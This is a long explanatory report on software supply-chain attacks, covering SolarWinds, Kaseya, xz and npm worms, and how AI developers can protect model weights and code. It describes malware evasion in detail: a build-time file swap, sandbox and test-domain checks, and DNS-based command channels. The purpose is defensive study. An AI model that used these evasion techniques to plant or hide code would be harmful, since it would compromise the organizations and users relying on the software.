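# Software supply-chain compromises as a route into hardened organizations, and what they imply for AI developers

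## How outside software comes to run inside a well-defended organization

In a software supply-chain compromise, an attacker corrupts software, tools or updates supplied by a vendor or an open-source project, and the victim installs them, usually as routine maintenance. This indirect route is mainly worthwhile against a hardened organization, meaning one with a capable security team and strong defences, because attacking it directly is difficult. Such an organization still runs a great deal of code that its own staff didn't write. The US research organization RAND (2024) says in a study of how to protect AI models from theft that outside code makes up a very significant share of most organizations' codebases, and often the majority. That share doesn't include the operating systems, monitoring tools and chat clients they buy.

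In 2017 Russian hackers targeting Ukraine spread the NotPetya malware through a tax-accounting program popular there, and it disrupted shipping, banking and healthcare far beyond the country. *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, uses the case as an example of a hijacked update. Attacks on open-source code have multiplied since. *Closing the Chain* (2025) cites industry counts of 929 malicious open-source packages in 2020 and 459,070 in 2024. These counts rise with more scanning as well as more attacks, and they don't show how many of the packages ever ran inside a well-defended company.

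### A signed update from a vendor

A company might run a vendor's network-monitoring product on one of its servers. To update the product, the vendor's programmers write the change as source code, the human-readable text of a program, and store it in a repository, a shared archive that records every edit. At this stage the company is trusting the vendor's staff and anyone who has managed to log in as one of them. The company's own defences play no part yet because the update has not reached its network.

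The build system comes next. It consists of the machines and scripts that turn source code into the finished program. Most firms run it through a build pipeline, also known as CI/CD, which automatically builds, tests and publishes software whenever its code changes. The customer now trusts every machine involved in the build. An intruder on one of them can add malicious code while the program is being assembled, without changing the source code, so a programmer who reviews the repository finds nothing wrong. For this reason SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software from tampering on its way to the user, treats source integrity and build integrity separately.

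The vendor then signs the result, using a secret private key to put a cryptographic mark on the program. A certification authority vouches that the matching public key belongs to the vendor, and the customer's computer uses that public key to check the mark. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) explains that a valid signature proves who controlled the code when it was signed and that nobody has changed it since. The signature does not rule out earlier tampering, and the paper lists the signing of malicious code among the threats to a signing system. *Software Supply Chain Attacks*, a paper from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, reports that some attackers have inserted malware before the vendor compiled and signed the code, so the malware carries a valid signature and antivirus software is less likely to catch it.

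Finally the customer's server downloads the update and installs it. The firewall lets the update in because the server opened the connection, to an address the customer approved. The installer checks the signature, which is genuine. Antivirus software looks for known malware and suspicious behaviour, and may find neither in a new file from an established publisher. Some vendors also suggest excluding parts of their product from antivirus scans. SolarWinds' *Files and directories to exclude from antivirus scanning for Orion Platform products* (2018) gives this advice for Orion, its network-management product, although it also notes that most Orion installations run alongside antivirus software without trouble.

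Once installed, the update has whatever rights the product has. CISA gives two reasons why organizations are so exposed. The first is that many products, including antivirus and IT management tools, need high privileges, and many that could work with less ask for more by default, which customers often accept without looking into it. Highly privileged products also tend to be installed on nearly every machine in the network, including the servers that control everyone's accounts. The second reason is that these products communicate with the vendor frequently. Malware needs contact with a command server, a machine the attacker uses to send it orders, and one more outgoing connection is hard to spot when the product already makes many.

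Most customers who install a corrupted update suffer nothing further. The attacker picks a few victims for a second stage, which is further malware or hands-on intrusion. According to MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, about 18,000 SolarWinds customers were exposed, and the US government assessed that a much smaller number suffered follow-on activity. That ratio should not reassure a hardened organization, because attackers save the second stage for victims of its kind.

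### An open-source package from a volunteer

Open-source code takes a shorter path with fewer formalities. A maintainer, who has the right to change an open-source project and publish its releases, uploads a new version to a package registry, a public service from which developers download packages. The main registry is npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A developer requests a package by name and receives the file currently published under that name, so whoever can publish under the name decides what everyone receives. Often that power comes from a token, a secret string that lets a person or program act under an account without a password. Maintainers commonly store a token in their build pipeline so that releases go out automatically.

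A developer who installs a package trusts its maintainer and many other people. Code that a program needs from outside is a dependency, and a dependency of a dependency is a transitive dependency. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) reports that modern web applications routinely pull in hundreds of npm packages, from a registry that hosts more than 3.57 million. Few developers could name most of the packages they use. The attacker who compromised axios, a popular JavaScript package, in 2026 took advantage of this by hiding the payload in a dependency. According to *npms defaults are bad* (2026), the attacker published a harmless version of an obscure package, followed it eighteen hours later with a malicious one, and made the compromised axios release depend on it.

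That attack ran on the victim's machine during installation. npm used to let every package, direct or transitive, run its own script while installing, though very few needed to. Since npm version 12 in July 2026, these scripts run only if the developer allows them (GitHub, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). This removes the quickest way for an attacker to run code, but a package's code still runs when a program uses it. The malicious Python package that Mistral (2026), the French AI developer, found under its own name on PyPI in May 2026 needed no install script. It started harvesting credentials as soon as a program on a Linux machine imported it.

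The developer's employer does not stop this because she typed the command under her own account, and the file came from a registry that the company's firewall has to allow for its engineers to work. A script then runs inside a programming tool, on a laptop where such tools run scripts all day. The laptop also holds the tokens and keys she needs for her job. The company's build pipeline later downloads the same package for the same legitimate reason, with no person watching, and the pipeline may hold the token the company uses to publish its own software.

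One supply-chain compromise can supply the access for another, which is called a cascading compromise. GitHub, which runs both npm and the largest host of open-source code, describes a common sequence in which the attacker takes over one project through a maintainer's account or a badly configured pipeline, steals credentials from the machines the malware reaches, and uses them to publish more malware. Mistral's compromise was of this kind. Attackers had published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of web-development tools, and an automated worm then led to corrupted releases of Mistral's packages. Mistral found an affected developer device during its investigation. The exposure window, when a malicious version could be downloaded, lasted about three hours on each registry.

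Release-age delays exist because that window is so short. They refuse package versions published less than a set time ago. Two other safeguards concern where a package comes from. A provenance attestation is a signed record of the source and build pipeline that produced a package. A reproducible build gives a bit-for-bit identical result when others repeat it from the same source, so outsiders can check a published file themselves. Neither shows whether the code is safe. The malicious TanStack versions carried valid provenance because the attacker had got them released through the project's own pipeline. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) identifies the weak assumption, which is that code from the real publisher does what it is claimed to do.

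### Altered product, exploited flaw, hostile supplier

Which safeguard would have helped depends on what the attacker did to the supplier. In the simplest case, the attacker alters the supplier's product. In December 2020 the security firm FireEye discovered a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds' Orion. The US and UK governments say officers of Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, planted it. In March 2023 hackers whom investigators tied to North Korea put malware into the desktop calling app of 3CX, a maker of business telephone software. The supplier in such a case is also a victim, and it ships something other than what its programmers wrote. A clean rebuild from the same source would produce a different file, so the tampering can be detected, at least in principle.

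In July 2021 REvil, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, exploited flaws in VSA, Kaseya's tool for administering computers remotely, and used it to push ransomware onto the machines that IT service firms managed for their clients. Rebuilding VSA from its source code and comparing the result with the shipped product would not have revealed a discrepancy, because the product was the one Kaseya had written. The flaws were so damaging because VSA's ordinary job is to run commands on other people's computers.

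Whether the Kaseya attack counts as a supply-chain attack depends on the definition. CISA describes an intruder who enters a vendor's network and tampers with the software before it ships, which excludes Kaseya. ODNI treats software supply-chain attacks as a subset of software-enabled attacks, a wider class that fits Kaseya better. The broad definition is the useful one for network defenders, because the ransomware reached its victims through software they had obtained from someone else, and under the narrow definition they would have had no reason to prepare for it.

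An attacker can also become the supplier. Someone using the name Jia Tan, whom many researchers suspect of working for a state, spent more than two years earning maintainer rights to xz utils, a set of compression tools found in most Linux systems. Jia Tan then released versions with a hidden backdoor, which an engineer noticed in March 2024. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) classes the xz attack as abuse of maintainership, separately from the SolarWinds attackers' compromise of a build system. The distinction matters because a hostile maintainer's signature is genuine, and SLSA explicitly excludes producers who intend to publish malicious software. Customers therefore have to judge whether to trust the maintainer, whom they often know only by a username.

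Trusted-relationship attacks are a related but separate technique. The intruder uses a third party's existing connection to the target, and the third party's software need not be involved. MITRE reports that the same SVR operation also gained entry through accounts at cloud service partners and through compromised certificates issued by the email-security firm Mimecast. A company that never used Orion could therefore still have been compromised.

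### What an AI developer has to protect

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. According to RAND, they appeal to thieves because stealing them avoids the cost of training. Among the leading models of 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may partly reveal, and the computing power to run it. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and restrictions on use.

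States want AI companies' technology. The security firm CrowdStrike attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies to China-linked hackers, and listed AI capabilities among the likely motives (eWeek, *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP*). In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of extracting capabilities from American models through millions of requests (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). By that account the companies stole no weights, but the effort gives a fair idea of the demand for these capabilities.

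Criminals have already broken into AI companies through the software supply chain. After the TanStack attack, the group behind it, TeamPCP, offered Mistral's files for sale, and Mistral confirmed an intrusion into a code management system but said the data was not part of its core code, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. OpenAI, hit in the same wave, said the attackers took limited credential material from code repositories that two affected employees could reach, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. These cases show that attackers can use a poisoned package to reach an AI developer's code and credentials. How much further they get depends on what those credentials give access to.

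Model weights can run to terabytes, and most people who use a model never need to read the whole file, so a developer can keep them on a few guarded servers. The research know-how behind a model is harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that it is scattered across code, documents, conversations and developers' hard drives. A malicious package on a researcher's laptop would therefore be running on a machine that holds some of it.

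An organization's own defenses don't cover its suppliers. CISA observes that organizations rarely control their whole supply chain and cannot compel every supplier to act quickly once something has gone wrong, so most of the useful work has to happen beforehand. Good internal security did not protect the victims of the SolarWinds compromise, which according to RAND included Microsoft, Intel, Cisco, the Pentagon and CISA itself. It is less certain how easily a given attacker could do the same to an AI company. The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about ordinary digital intrusion, but their views on the feasibility of supply-chain attacks varied widely.

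A developer's defensive tasks follow roughly the order in which outside code arrives. It starts with vendors' products, where it has to judge signed updates, decide what remote administration tools may do, and keep an infected employee computer away from the build system so that it does not pass the infection on to its own users. For open-source packages, it has to judge the maintainer and the release, check which pipeline built the package and from what source, fix the exact versions in use, and wait before taking new ones. It then has to list the outside code that can reach the model weights and limit what a poisoned component can do once it runs. With that list, the developer can weigh this route against others, such as stolen passwords and bribed employees, and decide how much of its security budget to spend on the supply chain.

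## Judging a vendor's signed updates: SolarWinds, 2020

Companies usually judge a vendor's update by the vendor's reputation, its answers to a security questionnaire and the signature on the file. In 2020 thousands of organizations relied on these and installed a backdoored update to Orion, SolarWinds' network-management product. Orion brought in 45% of SolarWinds' revenue in the first nine months of that year, according to the *Amended Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) against the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown. The SEC dropped the case before trial, so its account of events inside SolarWinds remains a set of allegations, though much of it quotes the company's own emails and chat messages.

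### How the backdoor got into a signed update

Nobody has established exactly when the attackers got in. In January 2021, SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* put the earliest suspicious activity in September 2019. By May 2021, SolarWinds had evidence that the attackers had used stolen credentials inside its systems for at least nine months before a test they ran in October 2019, which means they were there by January 2019. The SEC also gives January 2019, and alleges that they came in through the company's virtual private network (VPN) from a device SolarWinds did not manage. A network engineer had warned in June 2018 that such devices could connect. SolarWinds never settled on a route but named three likely ones: an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, and tricking an employee. Any of these could have given the attackers credentials for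 a VPN login, so the SEC's account is compatible with SolarWinds'.

The SEC alleges that the attackers took about seven million emails from more than 70 SolarWinds employees, some of them in the IT and security teams. SolarWinds believes they also copied source code for Orion and other products, although it could not recover the files to check. In October 2019 they made harmless changes to an Orion release, apparently to test whether they could add code to a build unnoticed. SolarWinds shipped that release to its customers (Krebs on Security, 2021), and no one raised an alarm.

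For the real attack they placed a tool called SUNSPOT on a server that built Orion. According to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by one of the firms that SolarWinds brought in to investigate, the tool started whenever the server did and looked once a second for Microsoft's build program. If it found that program at work on Orion, it did the following:

1. It checked that one particular source file was the version its makers expected.
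2. It saved a copy of that file and put a different version in its place, which contained a backdoor that investigators named SUNBURST.
3. The compiler, which turns source code into a program, read the altered file and built Orion from it in the normal way.
4. When the build had finished, SUNSPOT restored the original file and deleted the copy.

The attackers took the most care to avoid a failed build, since a developer investigating one might have found them. The check in the first step ensured that the new code would fit the old. They also suppressed compiler warnings that their code might have caused, and gave themselves a way to stop SUNSPOT that let any swap in progress finish first. CrowdStrike found that this copy of SUNSPOT was compiled on 20 February 2020, the day the attackers began inserting the backdoor, according to SolarWinds.

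SolarWinds then signed the corrupted files as it signed its other software. One of them has a valid signature dated 24 March 2020, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the first public report on the attack. The company offered the affected versions on its website that spring. In June the attackers removed their code from its build environment, but customers kept running the versions they had already installed.

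### What the update did on a customer's network

SUNBURST did nothing for the first 12 to 14 days after installation. *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) describes the checks it made after that. It ran only inside Orion's process, and only on a computer that belonged to a Windows domain, which a company uses to manage its computers and accounts together. It stopped if the domain's name contained "test", "solarwinds" or one of several names that appeared to refer to SolarWinds' internal labs and offices. If certain security or analysis programs were running, it paused and tried again later. It also changed the settings of some security services so that they would not start after the next reboot. The FireEye researchers believe these checks helped SUNBURST escape antivirus software and investigators for seven months.

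SUNBURST first contacted the attackers through a lookup in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that computers use to find the numeric address behind a name. It looked up a name under a domain that the attackers ran, and part of that name was an encoded form of the victim's own network name, so the attackers could tell which organization they had reached. Their reply looked like an ordinary numeric address, but SUNBURST treated certain ranges of addresses as instructions to keep waiting, become active or shut down for good. Another kind of reply gave the name of a command server, from which SUNBURST then took detailed instructions to run programs, copy files or reboot the machine.

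The attackers could thus activate or disable the backdoor at a single victim with one reply. Eckels and colleagues think the arrangement also let the attackers share less infrastructure between victims, which would have limited how much an investigator at one victim could learn about the others. The traffic to the command server imitated that of the Orion Improvement Program, which the product normally used to communicate with SolarWinds. A network administrator who saw the traffic would have had to know that program well to notice anything wrong.

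The attackers went on to a second stage at the victims they wanted. FireEye found at least one case in which they used a previously unknown loader, TEARDROP, to run a customized version of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks. After that they preferred to log in with real employees' credentials, from internet addresses in the victim's own country, and they deleted the backdoor once they had another way in. Removing Orion in December 2020 therefore did not necessarily remove the intruders. A disabled copy of SUNBURST also does not show that the attackers had lost interest, because they may have switched it off after finishing their work.

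The figure of 18,000 customers comes from SolarWinds' records of who downloaded an affected version. In May 2021 SolarWinds estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 of them through SUNBURST. Some customers had never installed the download, and others had put it on a server without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the attackers. For the remaining customers the company relied on a sample of DNS data, so the estimate is approximate. In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, the US official in charge of the response, counted nine federal agencies and about 100 private companies (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor*, 2021). Her total may be higher partly because it includes victims the same attackers breached by other means. By either count, the attackers followed up on fewer than 1% of recipients. Krebs on Security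 lists the Commerce, Energy, Treasury and Justice departments among the government networks where investigators had found TEARDROP.

### Who noticed first

Two customers noticed SUNBURST's activity before FireEye did. One was the US Justice Department, which the SEC calls "U.S. Government Agency A", though it quotes testimony in which Brown names the department. The department installed Orion on trial in May 2020, noticed the software contacting a website for no apparent reason, and told SolarWinds in June. SolarWinds engineers traced the traffic to the component that contained SUNBURST and saw that it was trying to send out information about the department's network, but they did not find out why.

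Brown thought either an attacker was already inside the department's network or someone was studying Orion for use in larger attacks. SolarWinds nevertheless rated the incident 0 on a scale from 0 to 3, and its rules required staff to tell the chief executive only about incidents rated 2 or higher. SolarWinds later described an early customer report without naming the customer. It said it had investigated with the customer and two outside security companies but had not determined the cause.

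In October 2020 a security firm reported that the same Orion component had downloaded a malicious file. SolarWinds employees told one another that this resembled the Justice Department's case. On a call in November the firm asked whether they had seen Orion behave like this before. According to the SEC, the employee who answered said no, then messaged a colleague, "Well I just lied." If the employee had answered honestly, two victims would have known about each other five weeks before anyone found the backdoor.

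In early December, FireEye discovered intruders in its own systems, concluded that they had probably come in through Orion, and took the shipped program apart to see what it did. Within days it had found the malicious code, and on 12 December it told SolarWinds' chief executive. FireEye's method probably mattered as much as its skill. Anyone at SolarWinds who checked the suspect component's source code would have found it clean, because the backdoor existed only in the finished program. FireEye had no source code, so it had to examine the program itself.

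### Which checks would have shown the change

A customer allowed to review Orion's source code would have found no malicious code. SolarWinds reports that the attackers never modified its source code repository, and SUNSPOT restored the original file on the build server after each build. Source review helps catch bad changes committed to the repository, whether by mistake or on purpose. To rely on it for more, the customer also needs evidence that the vendor built the shipped file from the reviewed source.

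SolarWinds signed whatever its build system produced, so the corrupted updates had valid signatures and checking them would have given no warning. Customers should still refuse unsigned updates, since otherwise an attacker could skip the build server and send them a fake update. Waiting a few weeks before installing would not have helped, because about nine months passed between the first corrupted update and its discovery.

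If the SEC is right, security questionnaires gave SolarWinds's customers false assurance. Many customers sent the company a detailed questionnaire before buying or renewing, and an internal presentation in 2017 warned that it would lose business without suitable answers. SolarWinds then published a "Security Statement" on its website and referred customers to it when they asked. The statement described a secure development process, enforced password rules and tightly limited access. One employee who read a draft called it "aspirational", and in January 2018 an email to senior managers conceded that the company did not do some of the things it described. By his own account to colleagues, Brown told one large customer in 2019 that partly fixed problems were fixed, so that the purchase could go ahead.

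SolarWinds could not have disclosed the altered build in a security questionnaire, because it did not know about it. Honest answers might still have put a careful customer off. The SEC alleges that too many employees had administrator rights and that the attackers used several such accounts to move from the corporate network to the development systems. A customer who knew how many employees had these rights could have concluded that the build server was easier to reach than it should have been. Answering yes or no takes a vendor no effort, so questionnaires are useful mainly when the customer asks for evidence, such as a log, a test report, or a short demonstration of who can log in to the build machines.

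A software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components in a program, would not have revealed SUNBURST. The attackers put their code inside a component that SolarWinds had written itself and that belonged in Orion, so the list would have been the same with or without the backdoor. Some SBOMs also include a fingerprint of each file, a short value that changes if the file does, but SolarWinds would have calculated it from the corrupted file. An SBOM becomes useful once a compromise is known. On 13 December 2020, every large organization had to find out quickly whether it ran an affected version of Orion and on which machines, and good records of what was installed where would have saved days.

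A customer can ask a vendor for the results of penetration tests, in which hired specialists attack the vendor's own network to find its weaknesses. Such a test might well have found SolarWinds' VPN gap or its excess of administrator accounts. It would have exposed SUNSPOT only if the testers had reached the build server and looked closely at what was running there, because the tool was disguised as part of Windows. The SEC alleges that an internal assessment in December 2017 recorded no penetration testing of the company's internal security, while the Security Statement listed penetration testing among the company's standard practices.

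The customer can also test the product before buying it, but SUNBURST's checks were well suited to defeating such tests. Testers tend to install a product on a new machine in an isolated lab, sometimes outside any Windows domain or in one with "test" in its name, and run analysis tools alongside it. Any of these conditions could have kept the backdoor inactive. Many tests also end within two weeks. Even a tester who did everything properly could therefore have accurately reported seeing no suspicious connections.

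The Justice Department did better with its trial because Orion was running in a real environment while someone paid attention to where it connected. Other customers could have done the same by installing the update on a server in an ordinary domain, giving it the access it would have in normal use, and recording its DNS lookups and outgoing connections for at least a month. An AI developer could do this before putting a monitoring product near its training machines, and it would take one server and some of an engineer's time. A patient attacker can still evade the test by setting a longer delay or activating the malware only at victims already on a list. The test also has to be repeated for every update, and few companies will manage that for more than a handful of their most privileged products. Blocking a server's outbound traffic takes less work per update, and SolarWinds says customers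 whose Orion server had no internet access could not have been affected.

A vendor, unlike its customers, can build its product more than once and compare the results. After the attack, SolarWinds began building its software in three environments with separate credentials and comparing the results, so an attacker now has to corrupt all three in the same way. The same comparison in October 2019, using an uncorrupted second environment, would probably have exposed the attackers' harmless test changes four months before the backdoor existed. The method works best with reproducible builds, because otherwise harmless differences between two builds can hide a malicious one. Customers should ask for this kind of comparison first, along with a recent example of one that failed and what the vendor did about it. A vendor that has run such checks for a year without a mismatch probably isn't reviewing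 the results.

Customers should also ask how the vendor handles reports it cannot explain. SolarWinds' own rules called for a higher rating when an incident affected several customers, but according to the SEC, its staff treated the Justice Department's report and the security firm's report as separate cases, each affecting one customer. A customer can ask who at the vendor sees all such reports together, and how soon that person would tell other customers that a product had made unexplained connections.

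### What vendors must disclose, as of late 2026

After the SolarWinds attack, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets administrative policy for federal agencies, required agencies to collect a signed security statement from software producers before using certain products. The requirement lasted a few years. On CISA's standard form, producers confirmed, among other things, that they separated and protected the environments in which they developed and built their software. That was the right subject to ask about, but the form was a self-attestation, so the government was relying on the vendor's word, as SolarWinds' customers had relied on the Security Statement.

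OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), OMB director Vought told agency heads that each is ultimately responsible for the security of what runs on their agency's network. He objected that the old rules had put compliance ahead of real investment in security and neglected insecure hardware, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). Agencies may still use the form and ask for an SBOM, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026). The administration had already dropped a plan to write the attestation into federal procurement regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

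OMB's complaint about compliance has some merit, since a vendor could have signed the form in good faith while SUNSPOT was running on its build server. The form was useful mainly because a large buyer asked every vendor the same questions about build environments, and someone at the vendor had to sign the answers. A private company has far less leverage than the US government, but an AI developer can still ask the same questions. It may have to, if fewer vendors now keep answers ready.

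The European Union has gone the other way with its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, which applies to most products with software in them sold on the EU market, including those of American vendors. Under its timetable, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours of learning of them. Severe incidents include those that have led, or could lead, to malicious code in a product, as happened at SolarWinds. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. Most of the remaining duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to draw up an SBOM that covers at least the product's direct dependencies, though they need not publish it. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

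The reporting duty probably would not have brought the SolarWinds attack to light sooner. The duty begins when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, and SolarWinds told the public within two days of FireEye's call. In June and October 2020 the company had unexplained reports and some worried employees, but it had not identified a vulnerability or an incident in its own systems. The threat of a fine might have led a cautious lawyer to report anyway, and that pressure may be the Act's main effect on cases like this one. The reporting rules have applied for less than three months, too short a time to know.

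In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. It was the first time the agency had personally charged someone in that role over alleged cybersecurity violations. Downes, Friedlander and colleagues (2024) report in *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* that Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case on 18 July 2024. They are lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell, which had filed a brief supporting SolarWinds on one of the main questions. The judge treated press releases and podcasts praising the company's security as puffery, too vague for an investor to rely on, and found its formal warnings to investors adequate. He also rejected the SEC's theory that weak cybersecurity breached a law on internal accounting controls, because that reading would have let the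 agency regulate the padlocks on a company's storage sheds.

SolarWinds staff had rated the two customer reports too low, but the judge also refused to conclude from this that the company's internal reporting system was defective. He reasoned that errors can happen even when a system is sound, and that the SEC's argument depended on hindsight. That may be the right standard for securities law, but a customer choosing a vendor has no reason to be as lenient, since a vendor that misreads two similar warnings in one year may misread a third.

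The one claim that survived concerned the Security Statement. The judge held that the SEC had alleged enough for a fraud case over what the statement said about access and passwords. He cited the allegations that SolarWinds gave out administrator access almost indiscriminately and that a researcher had found the password to one of its servers, "solarwinds123", in public view. He ruled that a false statement on a public website can support a securities fraud claim even if, as SolarWinds argued, it was meant for customers, not investors.

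No trial tested that claim. The parties told the court in July 2025 that they had settled in principle, and on 20 November 2025 they agreed to a dismissal with prejudice, so the SEC cannot bring the same case again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the decision as an exercise of the agency's discretion that does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the parties did not explain what had changed since July. The 2024 ruling still stands, and other courts may follow it but don't have to. It gives vendors a reason to keep false claims off their websites, but securities law protects people who bought the company's shares rather than its customers.

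Customers have to protect themselves by contract. A contract can make the vendor's questionnaire answers binding, so that a false one lets the customer terminate or claim damages. It can also require the vendor to compare independent builds, show the results on request, and tell the customer within a fixed time when anyone reports unexplained behaviour in the product. A small AI developer may not get such terms from a large vendor, but it can still decide which machines the product may run on and how much of the network it may control.

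## Deciding what a remote administration tool may do: Kaseya, 2021

Few products need as much control over a customer's network as a remote administration tool such as Kaseya's VSA. VSA's typical user is a managed service provider, a company that runs other businesses' IT under contract. Weaver argues in *What Happened in the Kaseya VSA Incident?* (2021) that nearly every business with more than two computers and fewer than a couple of hundred should hire such a provider, because its IT work is too complex to neglect but doesn't justify a full-time employee.

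The provider installs a small program, the agent, on each client computer. The agents carry out commands from a VSA server, which the provider runs itself or rents from Kaseya as a hosted service. One technician logged in to the server's web console can update machines, add users, install or remove programs and back up data for every client at once. SolarWinds' Orion also had privileged access, though customers bought it mainly for monitoring.

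### One job for every computer

On 2 July 2021, the Friday before the US Independence Day weekend, attackers using REvil's ransomware broke into VSA servers that providers ran themselves. The security firm Huntress (2021) reconstructed the break-in from logs and databases that affected providers shared. The attackers almost certainly exploited a flaw to get past the login, then uploaded files and ran their own commands on the server. They disabled the administrators' accounts, deleted logs, and created a job called "Kaseya VSA Agent Hot-fix" for the managed computers.

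The agents carried out the job as they would a routine update. According to Sophos' *Independence Day* (2021), the job tried to switch off the main protections in Microsoft's built-in antivirus, then unpacked the ransomware and ran it with the agent's system-level rights. The attackers set the encryption to start everywhere at 12:30 p.m. New York time. The waiting times in the copies of the job that Sophos and Huntress published suggest that it reached those computers at around 11 a.m. Kaseya (2021) says it learned of a possible attack at about 2 p.m., roughly an hour and a half after the encryption was due to start, and within an hour shut down its hosted service and told other customers to turn off their servers.

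Kaseya's *Incident Overview & Technical Details* reports that fewer than 60 customers, many of them service providers, were directly compromised, along with fewer than 1,500 businesses downstream. Huntress' *Recap*, written later that month, puts the downstream number at 1,500 to 2,000. Both count each business once, whatever its size, including the Swedish grocery chain Coop, which closed 800 stores according to the IT firm Robell Tech (2021). At one provider, Progressive Computing, the ransomware hit 2,500 computers at 80 clients simultaneously, according to Huntress' *How Progressive Computing Combated a Large-Scale Cyberattack*. If its clients were typical, 1,500 businesses would have had about 47,000 computers, far fewer than the million that REvil claimed.

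REvil asked most victims for $45,000 each. It also offered a key to unlock everyone's files for $70 million, roughly what 1,500 businesses would have paid separately. Kaseya says in *Updates Regarding VSA Security Incident* (2021) that it paid no ransom and obtained a working key from a third party on 21 July. The FBI had reportedly held such a key for nearly three weeks, according to a letter to its director from the House Oversight Committee (2021). The bureau withheld the key to avoid alerting the hackers to a planned operation against them, but their sites reportedly went offline before it began. By then some victims had paid or restored their data by hand.

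In November 2021, US prosecutors announced charges against Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a 22-year-old Ukrainian, for the attack (Justice Department, *Ukrainian Arrested and Charged with Ransomware Attack on Kaseya*). He was later sentenced to 13 years and seven months for his part in more than 2,500 ransomware attacks (Justice Department, *Sodinokibi/REvil Affiliate Sentenced for Role in $700M Ransomware Scheme*).

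### A flaw the vendor already knew about

Three months before the attack, volunteers at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), who look for security flaws and report them privately, had found one of the two flaws the attackers used. They found it while broadly investigating backup and system administration tools, as Oudshoorn explains in *Kaseya Case Update* (2021). The timeline in Breedijk's *Kaseya VSA Limited Disclosure* (2021) shows that DIVD told Kaseya about seven flaws on 6 April. Kaseya fixed one that month and three in May. On 26 June it fixed two more in its hosted service, including the one the attackers used six days later. Customers who ran their own servers got that fix on 11 July.

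DIVD found Kaseya more responsive than other vendors it had dealt with. DIVD also chose not to warn customers, because a warning to so many people could have tipped off criminals. Weaver suggested that the gang might have heard about the flaw from someone with advance notice, but he had no direct evidence of a leak.

Providers were therefore running a server with a serious flaw that they did not know about and could not fix. Two-factor login did not protect them either, since one victim told Huntress that it had been on for all users. Keeping the server off the public internet would have protected a provider even if it did not know about the flaw. Gevers (2021) reports in *Kaseya Case Update 2* that DIVD's scans initially found more than 2,200 publicly reachable VSA servers, and fewer than 140 after two days of urgent warnings. Most owners could evidently take their servers offline at short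 notice, at least for a few days.

### Was it a supply-chain attack?

The CyberWire's *The Kaseya ransomware attack* rejects the supply-chain label, at least in the narrowest sense of the term, because Kaseya found no sign of tampering with VSA's code. But a wider definition can be too broad to be useful. jericho (2021) points out in *What is a Supply Chain Anyway?* that if a flaw in outside software were enough, tens of thousands of attacks would qualify. The Equifax breach would be one, since the attackers used a flaw in an open-source component that the company had been slow to patch.

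The case for calling Kaseya a supply-chain attack is stronger from the client's side. A dentist's office with a locked computer had no VSA server to patch and had probably never dealt with Kaseya. The ransomware came from its own IT provider, through an agent it had accepted on its machines. Alrich (2021), in *Was Kaseya a supply chain attack?*, had believed that such an attack required someone to plant malware in a product, but gave up that view within a week. Even jericho, who excludes ordinary flaws, counts the compromise of a service provider as a supply-chain attack.

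The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2021), defines a supply-chain attack as an attack on a supplier followed by one on that supplier's customer. It lists Kaseya among 24 cases since January 2020. Writing within weeks of the incident, ENISA reported that attackers broke into Kaseya's own systems and sent out a malicious update from there, but Kaseya's investigation found that they had exploited its customers' servers. The case still meets ENISA's definition if the supplier is taken to be the service provider rather than Kaseya.

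Both sides are therefore right about different victims. The providers suffered an ordinary attack on a flaw in software they ran, and their clients suffered a supply-chain compromise. Weaver thought the label had little practical bearing, which is true for a business trying to recover its files, but the label matters more in choosing a remedy. A company that treated Kaseya as a repeat of SolarWinds would ask for independent builds, which would have matched the official release and revealed nothing. It might also delay updates, which helps against a corrupted release but leaves a known flaw open for longer.

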